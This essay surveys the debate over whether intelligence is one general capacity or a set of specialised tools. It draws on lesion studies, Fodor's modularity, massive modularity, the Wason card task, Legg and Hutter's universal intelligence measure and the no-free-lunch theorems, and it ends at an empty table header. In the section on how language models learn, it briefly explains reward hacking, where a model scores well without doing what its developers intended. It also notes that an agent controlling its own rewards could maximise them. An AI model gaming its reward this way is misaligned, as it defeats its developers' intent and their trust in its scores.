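# Is Intelligence One General Capacity or a Bundle of Specialised Tools?

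## The two pictures of intelligence and what depends on them

Psychologists, philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers have argued for over a century about what intelligence consists of. The general view holds that one capacity, or a few shared ones, largely explains performance across very different tasks, so whatever helps a person learn algebra also helps them mend a boiler or follow a lawsuit. The bundle view holds that intelligence is a collection of specialised tools, each fitted to its own kind of problem, with no single capacity behind them. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions, including examples of both views. The psychologist Arthur Jensen called intelligence "a general factor that runs through all types of performance", while his fellow psychologist Anne Anastasi called it "a composite of several functions".

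The dispute began over human intelligence, but it now applies to machines as well. People who expect an AI system to become generally intelligent often expect other abilities to come with that, such as understanding what its users mean or judging well which goals are worth pursuing.

### One dinner, described twice

Suppose a host is planning dinner for eight, and two of the guests have not spoken since a bad business deal. The host has to keep to a budget, remember an allergy, get three dishes to the table at the same time and seat those two apart without making it obvious. One of them has said "I may have to leave early", and the host has to work out whether that guest has a train to catch or would rather not come.

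On the general view, the host does the same kind of work throughout, holding the aim in mind, breaking it into steps, recalling relevant facts, checking the steps against each other and revising when two of them conflict. The cooking schedule and the seating plan differ only in content. Brain imaging gives this view some support. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* cites numerous studies in which much the same frontal and parietal regions become active whether people are holding items in memory, switching between tasks or solving a new problem. Damage to some of these regions is associated with disorganised behaviour and with losses in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems where past learning is of little use. Still, the same region could contain several distinct mechanisms, and *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*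 describes it as contentious whether fluid intelligence is a single ability or a cluster of abilities.

On the bundle view, the host has one tool for keeping track of who is on whose side, another for reading hints, another for timing and another for prices, so a host could be excellent at timing but terrible at reading hints. Patients with damage at the front of the brain seem to fit this view better. In 1928 the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed much of his own sister's right frontal lobe along with a tumour. She went home and resumed her duties, but as Leblanc (2019) recounts in *Against the Current*, Penfield later judged that she ran the household less well than before because of "a lack of capacity for planned administration". The psychologist Donald Hebb then studied six of Penfield's patients with large frontal removals. Their intelligence test scores improved or stayed in the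 normal range, but their executive function, the ability to organise their own activity, was deficient.

Later cases resemble the dinner even more closely. Chau, Law and colleagues (2025), in *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, describe eighteen patients with damage to the frontal pole, the foremost part of the brain. They generally performed normally on a well-structured planning puzzle but planned poorly when they had to arrange a trip for an imaginary couple within limits on cost and time. Three other patients with wider frontal damage had IQ scores above 112 but did particularly badly at running errands in a real shopping area.

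So planning a dinner probably draws on something that IQ tests miss. A defender of the bundle view will call it a separate tool, while a defender of the general view can blame the tests, because their problems are clearly defined and the general capacity may matter most when problems aren't. Chau and colleagues give this reply some support by arguing that the region manages many sources of information at once and reduces them to simpler features, which almost any complicated task would require.

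### Three meanings of "general"

Evidence of this kind settles less than it might, partly because "general" has three meanings and arguments slide between them.

In the plainest sense, an agent is general if it can do many kinds of task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review, describes a five-level scale of generality by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. It runs from a system that masters one game but cannot transfer the skill to a closely related one, up to a system that can do every human cognitive task. Much of the disagreement over whether human beings are general is about which standard to use. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that people are specialists. Magnus Carlsen plays chess better than any other human but far worse than a modern chess program. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and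 Elon Musk object that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are closer than they sound, because people can do a large share of the tasks they care about but only a minute share of all possible tasks.

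Breadth also depends on how hard the tasks are. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, compare two imaginary agents with the same average score, 0.625. One does consistently well on easy items and much worse on harder ones. The other succeeds on some items and fails others at every level of difficulty, and it fails everything in one of four domains. They count the first agent as more general because it covers the whole range of tasks up to a certain difficulty. Generality in this sense is separate from capability, which is roughly how hard a task an agent can do, so an assistant that could do a vast number of simple things and nothing else would be very general but not very capable.

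In psychology, by contrast, "general intelligence" usually refers to the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The general factor, or *g*, is a statistic that summarises this tendency. A single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human scores, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. But *g* describes a group and, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out, does not measure how general any one member of the group is.

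In the third, causal sense, "general" means that one mechanism contributes substantially to performance on many different tasks, which the general view asserts and the bundle view denies. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical regularity, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that would explain it. Several theories of intelligence accept some form of the regularity but reject the capacity.

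Each of the three can hold without the other two. A phone with a thousand separate programs, one for each task, would have only breadth. It could do many things, but nothing inside it would be a general capacity. If a factory made many such phones and picked a good or bad version of each program at random, a phone's score on one task would not predict its score on another.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, formally distinguish breadth from mechanism. They define a model's generality as its average performance over a range of tasks, a formula with no term for intelligence. Realism, as they call it, is the further assumption that performance on every task derives from a hidden quantity. They illustrate the difference with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for performance across all three games and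 succeeds. The second trains for handball and badminton only, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that no such quantity fits all three games. Dhar and colleagues stipulate these outcomes, so the example is not evidence about real robots. The successful robot also learns a representation that transfers across the games, which looks much like a shared mechanism. They are still right on the narrower point that one can measure breadth without knowing what produces it.

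Test scores can correlate without showing breadth or a shared faculty. Suppose children from rich and poor schools take a spelling test and a swimming test. Their scores will probably correlate because the richer schools have more teachers and more pools, but two tests cover too few tasks to show breadth, and nobody would posit a single faculty for spelling and swimming. Real cases are less clear. Researchers have reported a general factor in mice, but across a small range of tasks. Krakauer found that all 28 correlations among eight AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) were positive across a sample of language models. The sample is small, and developers tend to improve everything from one release to the next, so later models would score higher on every test whether or not a single mechanism produced the scores.

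Skills can share a single learning mechanism without being broad or positively correlated. If we train a hundred copies of one learning program, each on a different game, the same procedure produces every skill. But each copy plays only its own game well, so a high score on one game goes with low scores on the rest. A mechanism that can learn many skills may therefore have few of them at any given moment.

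It is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether it relies on a general mechanism or specialised ones. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) gives the example of chess, where both general and game-specific methods can beat the best human players, so a win alone is not evidence of either. An extreme case is "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation. It uses the same lookup operation for every subject, but its ability to converse comes entirely from the stored replies. Defenders of the general view do not have this sort of single operation in mind.

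Treating a correlation as a mechanism may have shaped what people expect of AI. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, the essayist Richard Hanania suggested that the public fights over *g* had primed people to picture intelligence as something real, on a single scale that includes other species and machines. The correlation is among human test scores, so it does not establish such a scale.

### Means and ends

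The host also has to decide what the dinner is for. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Seating the enemies apart is instrumental to a peaceful evening. The peaceful evening may itself be instrumental, if the host ultimately wants the two to make up. Another host may want the peaceful evening for its own sake. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to a given goal, whatever that goal is.

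This distinction separates two kinds of choice between goals. Suppose the host wants to save money on the wine and also to serve a good one, and wants both only for the sake of a successful evening. The host can then ask which choice would help the evening more, which is a question about means. But suppose the host values being honest with one guest and sparing another guest's feelings, each for its own sake. With better forecasting, the host will know what each choice would sacrifice, but will still have to decide which sacrifice to accept.

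Definitions of intelligence differ on whether it includes this second job. Legg and Hutter drew on the definitions they had collected to write their own, which says that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this idea into a formula for machines. The definition takes the goals as given, so a host who succeeds in poisoning the guests counts as no less intelligent than one who feeds them. Robert Sternberg's definition, skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life", also takes the goals as given. Cyril Burt excluded the second job more firmly, calling intelligence a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral".

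On the other side, George Stoddard listed "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity, alongside difficulty and abstractness, so a clever fraud would presumably show less intelligence than an equally clever medical cure. Alfred Binet, who helped devise the first practical intelligence test, is harder to place. He made judgement, or "good sense", the fundamental faculty. Good sense ordinarily includes seeing that an aim is foolish, but Binet also described it as the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances, which seems to concern means rather than aims. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, arranges definitions of intelligence in levels. At the lowest, an agent chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals. The fullest level adds, among much else, purposes, which are aims that "truly matter" to the agent, though having purposes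 is different from judging them well.

A person can also judge well in words but fail to act on that judgement. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) describes E.V.R., an accountant who had a tumour removed from beneath his frontal lobes. Afterwards his verbal IQ was 120, and he gave sensible answers to hypothetical ethical dilemmas. But he lost his savings in a business partnership, lost several jobs and could not buy small items without studying brands and prices at length. One patient proves little about minds in general, but his case is a reason not to treat good answers about goals as proof that conduct will follow them.

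How we define intelligence does not settle what a capable system would do. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, calls a machine that pursued one goal and ignored all others "artificially stupid". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, by contrast, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Someone who includes good ends in the definition of intelligence can deny that a ruthless machine is intelligent, but the machine would be just as effective.

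### How a language model learns

Much of the newer evidence comes from language models, AI systems that learn first from text. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed an enormous quantity of text to a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the fragment that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Recipes, proofs and quarrels are all easier to predict with some grasp of their subject, and sometimes of what the writer wants, so the model picks up a wide range of abilities from this one task. Developers next train the model to follow instructions and solve problems. They usually begin with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen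 set of examples, such as good answers to requests. They then train with reward, in which the model makes attempts at a task and a person, another model or an automatic check (such as whether a piece of code runs) scores each one. The procedure makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Because it uses only the score, a model can learn reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers meant to reward. A single network trained in this way might develop one mechanism that serves many tasks or many separate mechanisms, and knowing how it was trained is not enough to tell which.

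### What depends on the answer

This topic raises three related questions. Is intelligence one capacity or many tools? Does it include reading other people's intentions and settling conflicts between goals, or are those separate abilities that a mind must also have? And does either answer give a reason to expect that people could not use an intelligent system for harmful ends, or that it would not pursue such ends itself?

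If intelligence is mostly one general capacity, the ability that lets a system plan the dinner might also let it understand the guest's hint. That would give some protection against a machine that follows orders so literally that the result is disastrous. It would give much less protection against a user with bad intentions, since a swindler has to read people at least as accurately as a host does. If intelligence is a bundle of specialised tools, a system could plan superbly and still miss the hint, and its makers would have to supply that understanding separately. They might also hope to leave out the dangerous tools, provided that the skills needed for harm are separate from the skills that make the system useful.

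## How a mind made of specialised parts would work

The bundle view has to explain what a mental tool is, and the best-known explanation comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception and the understanding of speech depend on modules, parts of the mind that each handle one kind of problem, but he did not think reasoning works this way. Evolutionary psychologists, who explain mental abilities by the problems human ancestors had to solve, later extended the idea to the whole mind and changed what "module" meant.

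### Fodor's modules

Fodor listed nine features of a module, and hearing a sentence in one's own language illustrates most of them. The process responds only to speech. It is automatic, because an English speaker cannot hear English as noise. It is also fast, and people who repeat speech as they hear it lag only about a quarter of a second behind. Listeners become aware of the meaning but not of the steps that produce it. The output is "shallow", which roughly means that it takes little computation and is not very specific. The process relies on particular brain circuits, breaks down in characteristic ways when those circuits are damaged, and develops in children on much the same schedule everywhere.

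The remaining mark is encapsulation, a module's inability to use information held elsewhere in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that a system can lack some of the nine marks and still be a module, but that Fodor treated encapsulation as more or less essential. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point outwards on one line and inwards on the other, and one line looks longer. Someone who measures the lines will know that they are equal but will still see them as unequal, because that knowledge doesn't affect what the visual system produces. Fodor thought encapsulation was useful, since an animal that saw what it hoped or expected to see, rather than what was there, would not survive long.

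Even these cases may not be fully sealed off. Some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune to the illusion, and children are more susceptible than adults in the same society. Years of experience apparently tune the visual system, although a newly learned fact does not. Speech is a harder case for Fodor. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners report hearing "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. Their knowledge of axles and oranges seems to affect what they hear.

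### Why Fodor stopped at perception

In Fodor's scheme, modules supply information to "central systems", which form beliefs and make plans. He argued that central systems cannot be modules because anything a person knows may bear on what they should believe. The host who wonders why a guest might leave early could draw on a news report about a rail strike, a remark from last month or the guest's face when the seating plan came up. Fodor took science as his model, where "our botany constrains our astronomy" if anyone can find the connection. People also prefer beliefs that fit simply with everything else they believe. An encapsulated system could not consult all of these beliefs, so central systems are not encapsulated and therefore, by Fodor's definition, not modular.

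Fodor's argument needs only the claim that ordinary thinking draws on information from many areas. That is hard to deny, even though scientists can spend decades on a question and everyday decisions often have to be made quickly. Carruthers, a philosopher who defends modules in central thought, instead loosens the definition of a module so that it can use some outside information, but not all of it. Such modules could help to form beliefs, but they are not modules in Fodor's sense.

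Fodor was gloomy about his own conclusion, because he held that the more widely a mental process draws on what a person knows, the less anyone understands it. His argument therefore supports the general view for these wide-ranging processes but doesn't explain how they work.

### Modules all the way through

According to the massive modularity hypothesis, the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason, plan and decide. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby developed the hypothesis in the 1980s and 1990s, and compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife. Steven Pinker, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and Carruthers have defended versions of it. Researchers have since proposed modules for recognising faces, judging number, detecting kin, feeling jealousy and attributing beliefs to other people, among many others.

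These modules need few of Fodor's nine marks of modularity. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban argued that a module is a functionally specialised mechanism, one that evolved to do a particular job and accepts only certain kinds of input. It may be slow, open to conscious control, or able to access a great deal of information. They borrow Pinker's example of an internet search engine, which does one specialised job but draws on the whole internet.

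The main argument for massive modularity starts from the number of possibilities any thinker faces. A planner choosing among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion sequences to compare. Similarly, any set of observations fits an unlimited number of explanations, and the sentences a child hears are compatible with many grammars besides the right one. A procedure with no built-in knowledge of its problem would have to search through all of these possibilities. Barrett and Kurzban argue that a mechanism with a narrow function can avoid the search because its design already incorporates information about the problem. A system for choosing food, for instance, need only consider information relevant to the nutritional value of the available food. Natural selection should therefore have favoured many specialised mechanisms over a few general ones.

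The argument does show that a mind needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but modules are not the only way. The philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out that a system can have access to a huge store of information without searching all of it, just as someone can look up one word in a dictionary without reading the rest. He also doubted that a large set of specialised devices would do better than a few general problem-solvers that consult a library of specialised programs. The knowledge doesn't have to be inborn either. A learner that began with a general procedure could acquire knowledge about food, faces and grammar, and so develop specialised skills that evolution had not shaped individually.

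Carruthers also argues that complex organisms evolve a little at a time, which requires parts that can change separately, and that the mind should be no exception. But some traits cannot change separately. The number of lungs an animal has depends on the same developmental mechanisms as the symmetry of its body, and there is evidence that evolution cannot enlarge one area of the brain without changing the others. The case for massive modularity therefore depends largely on whether researchers can find the modules.

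### Simple rules instead of modules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a different answer to the problem of too many possibilities. He describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, simple rules that use only a small part of the available information. One of them, "take-the-best", is for choosing between two options, such as deciding which of two cities is larger. A person considers the most reliable clue first, perhaps whether either city is a national capital. If only one is, they choose it and stop. Otherwise, they move on to the next most reliable clue, such as whether either city has a major football team. They never add the clues together. In simulations that Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996, the rule was about as accurate as multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues at once.

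Cosmides and Tooby divide the mind by subject, so that one tool deals with cheats and another with predators. Gigerenzer divides it by procedure. His take-the-best rule could help someone choose between cities, wines or job applicants, provided that a few clues carry most of the useful information. It will do badly where many clues matter about equally. His tools therefore work well across many subjects but only under certain conditions, and none of them needs much built-in knowledge about any topic. This is still a bundle view, because no single rule handles most problems. Like massive modularity, it does not explain how a person picks the right tool for the occasion.

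### Four cards and a search for cheats

The most famous evidence for a specialised reasoning module comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, G, 7 and 8. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 7 on the other. Participants must choose only the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

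The answer is A and 8. The A might have a number other than 7 on its back, and the 8 might have an A, and either would break the rule. The 7 is irrelevant because the rule does not say that only an A can go with a 7. Only about 10 per cent of people get this right, and most choose either the A alone or the A and the 7.

Now suppose the cards stand for four people in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides show beer, cola, 16 years old and 22 years old. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same as before.

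Cosmides proposed that people do better on the bar problem than on the letters and numbers because it engages a mechanism for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement attached to it. Cooperation between unrelated individuals could hardly have evolved unless people could spot those who took and gave nothing back. Familiarity does not explain the difference, because people do badly on many familiar rules and well on some unfamiliar ones. *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) reports typical success rates of 5 to 30 per cent for abstract or descriptive rules and 65 to 80 per cent for "social contracts", rules that attach a requirement to a benefit.

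Changing people's point of view also changes their answers. Barrett and Kurzban describe an experiment with the rule that anyone who has worked for 15 years gets a pension. People who imagined themselves as workers tended to look for employers who had withheld a pension that was due, while those who imagined themselves as employers tended to look for workers who had received an unearned pension. Both groups read the same rule, so formal logic alone cannot explain why they chose different cards.

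But people do equally well on precautionary rules such as "if you work with toxic chemicals, then you have to wear a safety mask", even though breaking them cheats nobody. Defenders of the cheat detector can explain this by adding a separate mechanism for hazards, while their opponents can suppose that one broader mechanism handles every rule about what people may or must do.

### The patient R.M.

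Stone and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by studying a man known as R.M. A bicycle accident in 1974 had damaged the underside of his frontal lobes and the front of his temporal lobes. It had also cut off the main input to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, on both sides of his brain. His IQ was in the normal range, at 92 for verbal tasks and 102 for others. If one mechanism handled both kinds of rule, damage to it should have harmed his reasoning about both.

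R.M. solved 70 per cent of the precaution problems, close to the 71 per cent average of the 37 people in the comparison group. He solved only 38.9 per cent of the social contract problems, while the group averaged 69.8 per cent. The gap between his two scores was about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average gap. Two other patients with extensive damage in overlapping areas showed almost no gap, so the amount of damage does not explain the result. The problems R.M. got wrong were also not the ones other people found hardest. His family reported a similar difficulty in everyday life, where he did not realise when someone was taking advantage of him.

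This is good evidence that reasoning about social contracts and reasoning about precautions depend on at least partly separate abilities, but weaker evidence that the ability R.M. lost is a cheat detector. He also had trouble recognising words for mental states and noticing when someone had accidentally said something insulting. He might still have been able to reason about rules in general, but understood people's motives too poorly to see what the social problems were about. Results from one patient can't show which explanation is right. Stone and colleagues say that a patient with the reverse pattern, good with social contracts and bad with precautions, would greatly strengthen their case.

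### Solving the puzzle by understanding the sentence

Sperber defends massive modularity, but he thinks the card task tells us little about reasoning. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) argues that most people solve it, or fail to, by trying to understand the rule. Listeners look for an interpretation that tells them enough to be worth the effort and stop when they find one. When people hear that a card with an A has a 7 on the other side, they take the speaker to mean that there are cards with both, so they check the A and the 7. But sometimes a speaker uses an "if" sentence to deny something. If Peter suggests buying cheap champagne and Mary answers "If it is real champagne, then it is expensive", she means that no real champagne is cheap. A listener who hears the rule as a denial will look for what it denies, and will choose the right cards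 without doing any logic.

It follows that people should succeed on factual rules that don't involve cheating, as long as the exception is easy to think of and worth knowing about. Sperber and colleagues tested this with several stories. In one, a council clerk who believes that unmarried men take no interest in children bets that if a volunteer for a childcare scheme is male, he is married. The exception is a bachelor, which is a familiar idea and the subject of the bet. In this version, 65 per cent of participants chose the right cards, compared with 16 per cent when the clerk bet that any male volunteer would have dark hair.

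In another story, a prince boasts that his country has no serious economic problems. One group had to test his claim that everyone of working age has a job, which an unemployed person would disprove. The other group had to test his claim that everyone over 65 is without a job, which a working pensioner would disprove, but working pensioners don't matter to anyone in the story. Both groups had the same background and the same four cards, but 70 per cent of the first group answered correctly and only 25 per cent of the second. In a third experiment, about a sect leader accused of arranging births to virgins, 78 per cent of students answered correctly, compared with 26 per cent when the same students tried a version with letters and numbers. The groups were small, between 17 and 27 people, but the differences were large and all in the predicted direction.

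Relevance can also make people fail on rules about what is permitted. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, produced more than 80 per cent wrong answers on such rules by changing which cases seemed relevant. Cosmides, Tooby and Laurence Fiddick replied to the relevance account that a well-designed mind should use the most specialised tool that fits a problem, so a cheat detector should take precedence over general comprehension. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, answer that comprehension has to come first, because a cheat detector cannot work on a written story until the reader has understood it. By then the reader may already have what looks like an answer. They add that some of Cosmides's problems asked directly whether someone had got away with cheating. Those problems only require participants to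 pick out the two features that define a cheat, and people do equally well with the two features that define a glider.

The relevance account explains more of the card results than the cheat detector does, because it predicts that people can succeed when no cheating is involved and can fail even when the rule is a permission rule. It explains R.M.'s results less easily, because social contracts and precautions both forbid something and so should both direct attention to the right cards. Defenders of the relevance account could reply that R.M. no longer found cheating an obvious thing to look for. If so, he should also do badly on factual problems that depend on following a social story, such as the one about the bachelors.

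Sperber objects that the card task mostly measures comprehension, so it is a poor way to find out whether people have a special tool for detecting cheats. This objection doesn't show that reasoning is general, and Sperber himself thinks that a module handles understanding speech.

### Language without reasoning, and reasoning without language

Stronger evidence for separate parts comes from people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In 2005 the psychologist Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could no longer use grammar to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. All three could still do arithmetic, including subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters as word order does in English. Varley had earlier studied a man with similarly severe language loss who could still reason about causes and work out what another person falsely believed.

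Brain imaging also provides evidence of specialisation. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues locate each person's language areas by comparing brain activity when they read sentences with activity when they read lists of made-up words, then test whether those areas respond to anything else. In a study published in 2011, most of the areas responded little or not at all to arithmetic, music or holding items in memory. Earlier researchers had often reported that Broca's area, a frontal region long associated with speech, also takes part in other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues later found two adjacent kinds of tissue there, one that responds to language and one that belongs to the multiple-demand network, a set of regions active in many difficult tasks. Averaging brain scans from many people can make the two hard to distinguish.

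So fluent language and good reasoning need not come from the same mechanism, and a mind could have one without the other. But the patients had all learned language before they lost it, so their cases do not show that a person could learn arithmetic without it. This evidence also does not show that reasoning divides into many parts. A specialised language system next to a general reasoning system is close to what Fodor proposed in 1983, and the multiple-demand regions look more like evidence for the general view.

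### What sends a problem to the right module

If the mind consists entirely of specialised parts, something has to send each problem to the part that can solve it. Fodor argued in 2000 that this cannot work without a general mechanism. If a mind had one module for triangles and another for squares, something would have to identify each shape before it reached the right module. That mechanism would have to accept both triangles and squares, so it would be more general than either module. One could put more specialised devices in front of it, but those would need a sorter too.

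Barrett and Kurzban reply that no separate mechanism has to sort information and send it to the right module. They compare modules to enzymes, which float among many kinds of molecule and bind only to those that fit them. Eyes and ears are both exposed to light and sound, but eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound, without anything routing the signals. Perception could similarly place its results in a shared pool, from which each module takes whatever matches its template.

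This shows that a central sorter is not logically necessary. But light differs physically from sound, whereas nothing in the sound of a sentence marks it as an offer, a threat or a trick. A cheat detector could apply its template only after some other process had worked out that the people involved had made a deal, and that process might have to draw on almost anything the listener knew.

The enzyme model also doesn't explain what happens when several modules respond at once. The guest's remark about leaving early may engage one module for timetables and another for hints, and the host has to act on one reading or combine them. The same issue arises in an experiment that Barrett and Kurzban discuss, in which people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces even though they knew it was only fudge. Barrett and Kurzban take this as evidence that disgust does not respond to this sort of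 knowledge. Critics had objected that people would eat the fudge for a fairly small payment. Barrett and Kurzban are right that the payment does not show that the disgust has gone away. But a person who accepts the money has weighed it against the disgust, and whatever does the weighing must take account of both. Barrett and Kurzban expect specialised systems to do this work too. But if one system can weigh disgust against money, hunger, danger and loyalty, it is hard to see how it differs from what supporters of the general view call general.

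They reply that every mechanism accepts only some kinds of input. Even the rule of logic that lets us infer "the match is off" from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" works only on statements of a certain form, so they count it as specialised. That is a fair use of the word, but the rule applies equally to football, tax and chemistry. If "specialised" is defined this broadly, someone who believes in general intelligence could accept massive modularity without changing their mind.

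Carruthers asks a related question: how could a mind of separate modules combine what they produce? For example, deciding to seat a guest with an allergy near the door, away from an old enemy, requires combining facts about food, space and loyalty. Carruthers suggests that language combines them, since a sentence can bring together words about anything. The aphasia patients kept several kinds of reasoning after losing most of their grammar, which is evidence against this idea but does not refute it. Arithmetic stays within one subject, so a fairer test would ask such patients to solve problems that involve several.

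### Whether the two sides disagree

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the whole dispute rests on a misunderstanding, because Fodor and the evolutionary psychologists were describing the mind at different levels. At what they call the intentional level, we talk about a person who believes, wants and decides. At the functional level, we talk only about mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs and leave out the person, just as we can explain digestion by describing enzymes without mentioning anyone who digests. At a third level, we describe the physical brain.

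Pietraszewski and Wertz place Fodor's modules at the intentional level. A module in this sense is a part of the mind that "you" cannot reach, which is why lines of equal length can still look unequal after you have measured them. A mind made wholly of such parts would be a collection of sealed-off reflexes, and Fodor's followers were right to find that absurd. Evolutionary psychologists were working at the functional level, where even the deciding self is the product of many mechanisms. At that level, calling the whole mind modular means little more than that evolved mechanisms produce everything it does, which Pietraszewski and Wertz regard as obvious. They recommend giving up the word "module". Pinker seems to agree, at least about the word. In comments published in Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (2020), he calls it "a misleading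 metaphor" and prefers to speak of specialisation.

This explains much of the heated argument, but it does not resolve the disagreement. We can describe encapsulation without mentioning a self by saying that the mechanisms for vision do not take the results of measuring as an input. Pietraszewski and Wertz accept that this description makes sense but deny that it is what Fodor meant. Egeland (2024) objects in *Making sense of the modularity debate* that most defenders of massive modularity don't just claim that mechanisms have functions. They also claim that each mechanism deals with a limited subject, which many of their opponents deny.

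Egeland's version is the one that matters for the bundle view, because people who agree that evolution produced the mind's mechanisms can still disagree about whether very different tasks rely mostly on the same few mechanisms. Pietraszewski and Wertz themselves allow for a good deal of sharing. They point out that making a chair and making a canoe are different processes, but both may use the same hammer and saw.

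## How one general procedure could serve many tasks

On the bundle view, a mind can cope with too many possibilities because each of its tools already contains knowledge about one kind of problem. Supporters of the general view must explain how a single procedure could succeed at tasks that played no part in its design. Computer scientists have studied an extreme version of this problem, asking how to score a procedure on every possible task and whether any procedure could do well on all of them.

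### A score that covers every environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter turn their definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, can be any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone keeps tossing two coins, and the agent receives a dollar whenever it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, it can do no better than guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. E contains every environment of this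 kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. An environment's weight in the total is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The weighted sum, Υ(π), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

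The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will sometimes be wrong, but mostly in environments with low weights.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score on this measure because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight and takes the action with the highest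 expected reward. It is the purest form of the general view because it uses one calculation for every task, but no computer could carry out that calculation.

The environment sets the reward, so the measure does not assess which goals are worth having. Reversing what an environment rewards usually takes only a short addition to its program. An environment that rewards curing patients therefore gets about the same weight as one that rewards infecting them, and an agent would have to do well in both to get a near-perfect score. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate model would include a separate "goal system" to judge what happens and give out the reward. They do not make it part of the agent, because an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum.

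Critics have concentrated on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of programming language also matters. Legg and Hutter pointed out that changing the language alters the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. But a difference of twenty bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a contrived choice of language can bring any computable agent close to the top of the scale. The measure therefore requires a prior judgement about which environments should count most.

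### Why no learner is best at everything

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s, show why some such judgement is unavoidable. In the best-known version, all learning procedures perform equally well on cases they have not seen, if we average over every possible problem and count each one equally.

A very small example shows why. Suppose there are only two points, A and B, and each has the value 0 or 1, so there are four possible problems. A learner sees the value at A and has to predict the value at B. One learner always predicts that B has the same value as A, another that B has the opposite value, and a third that B is 0.

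| Value at A | Value at B | "Same" | "Opposite" | "Always 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
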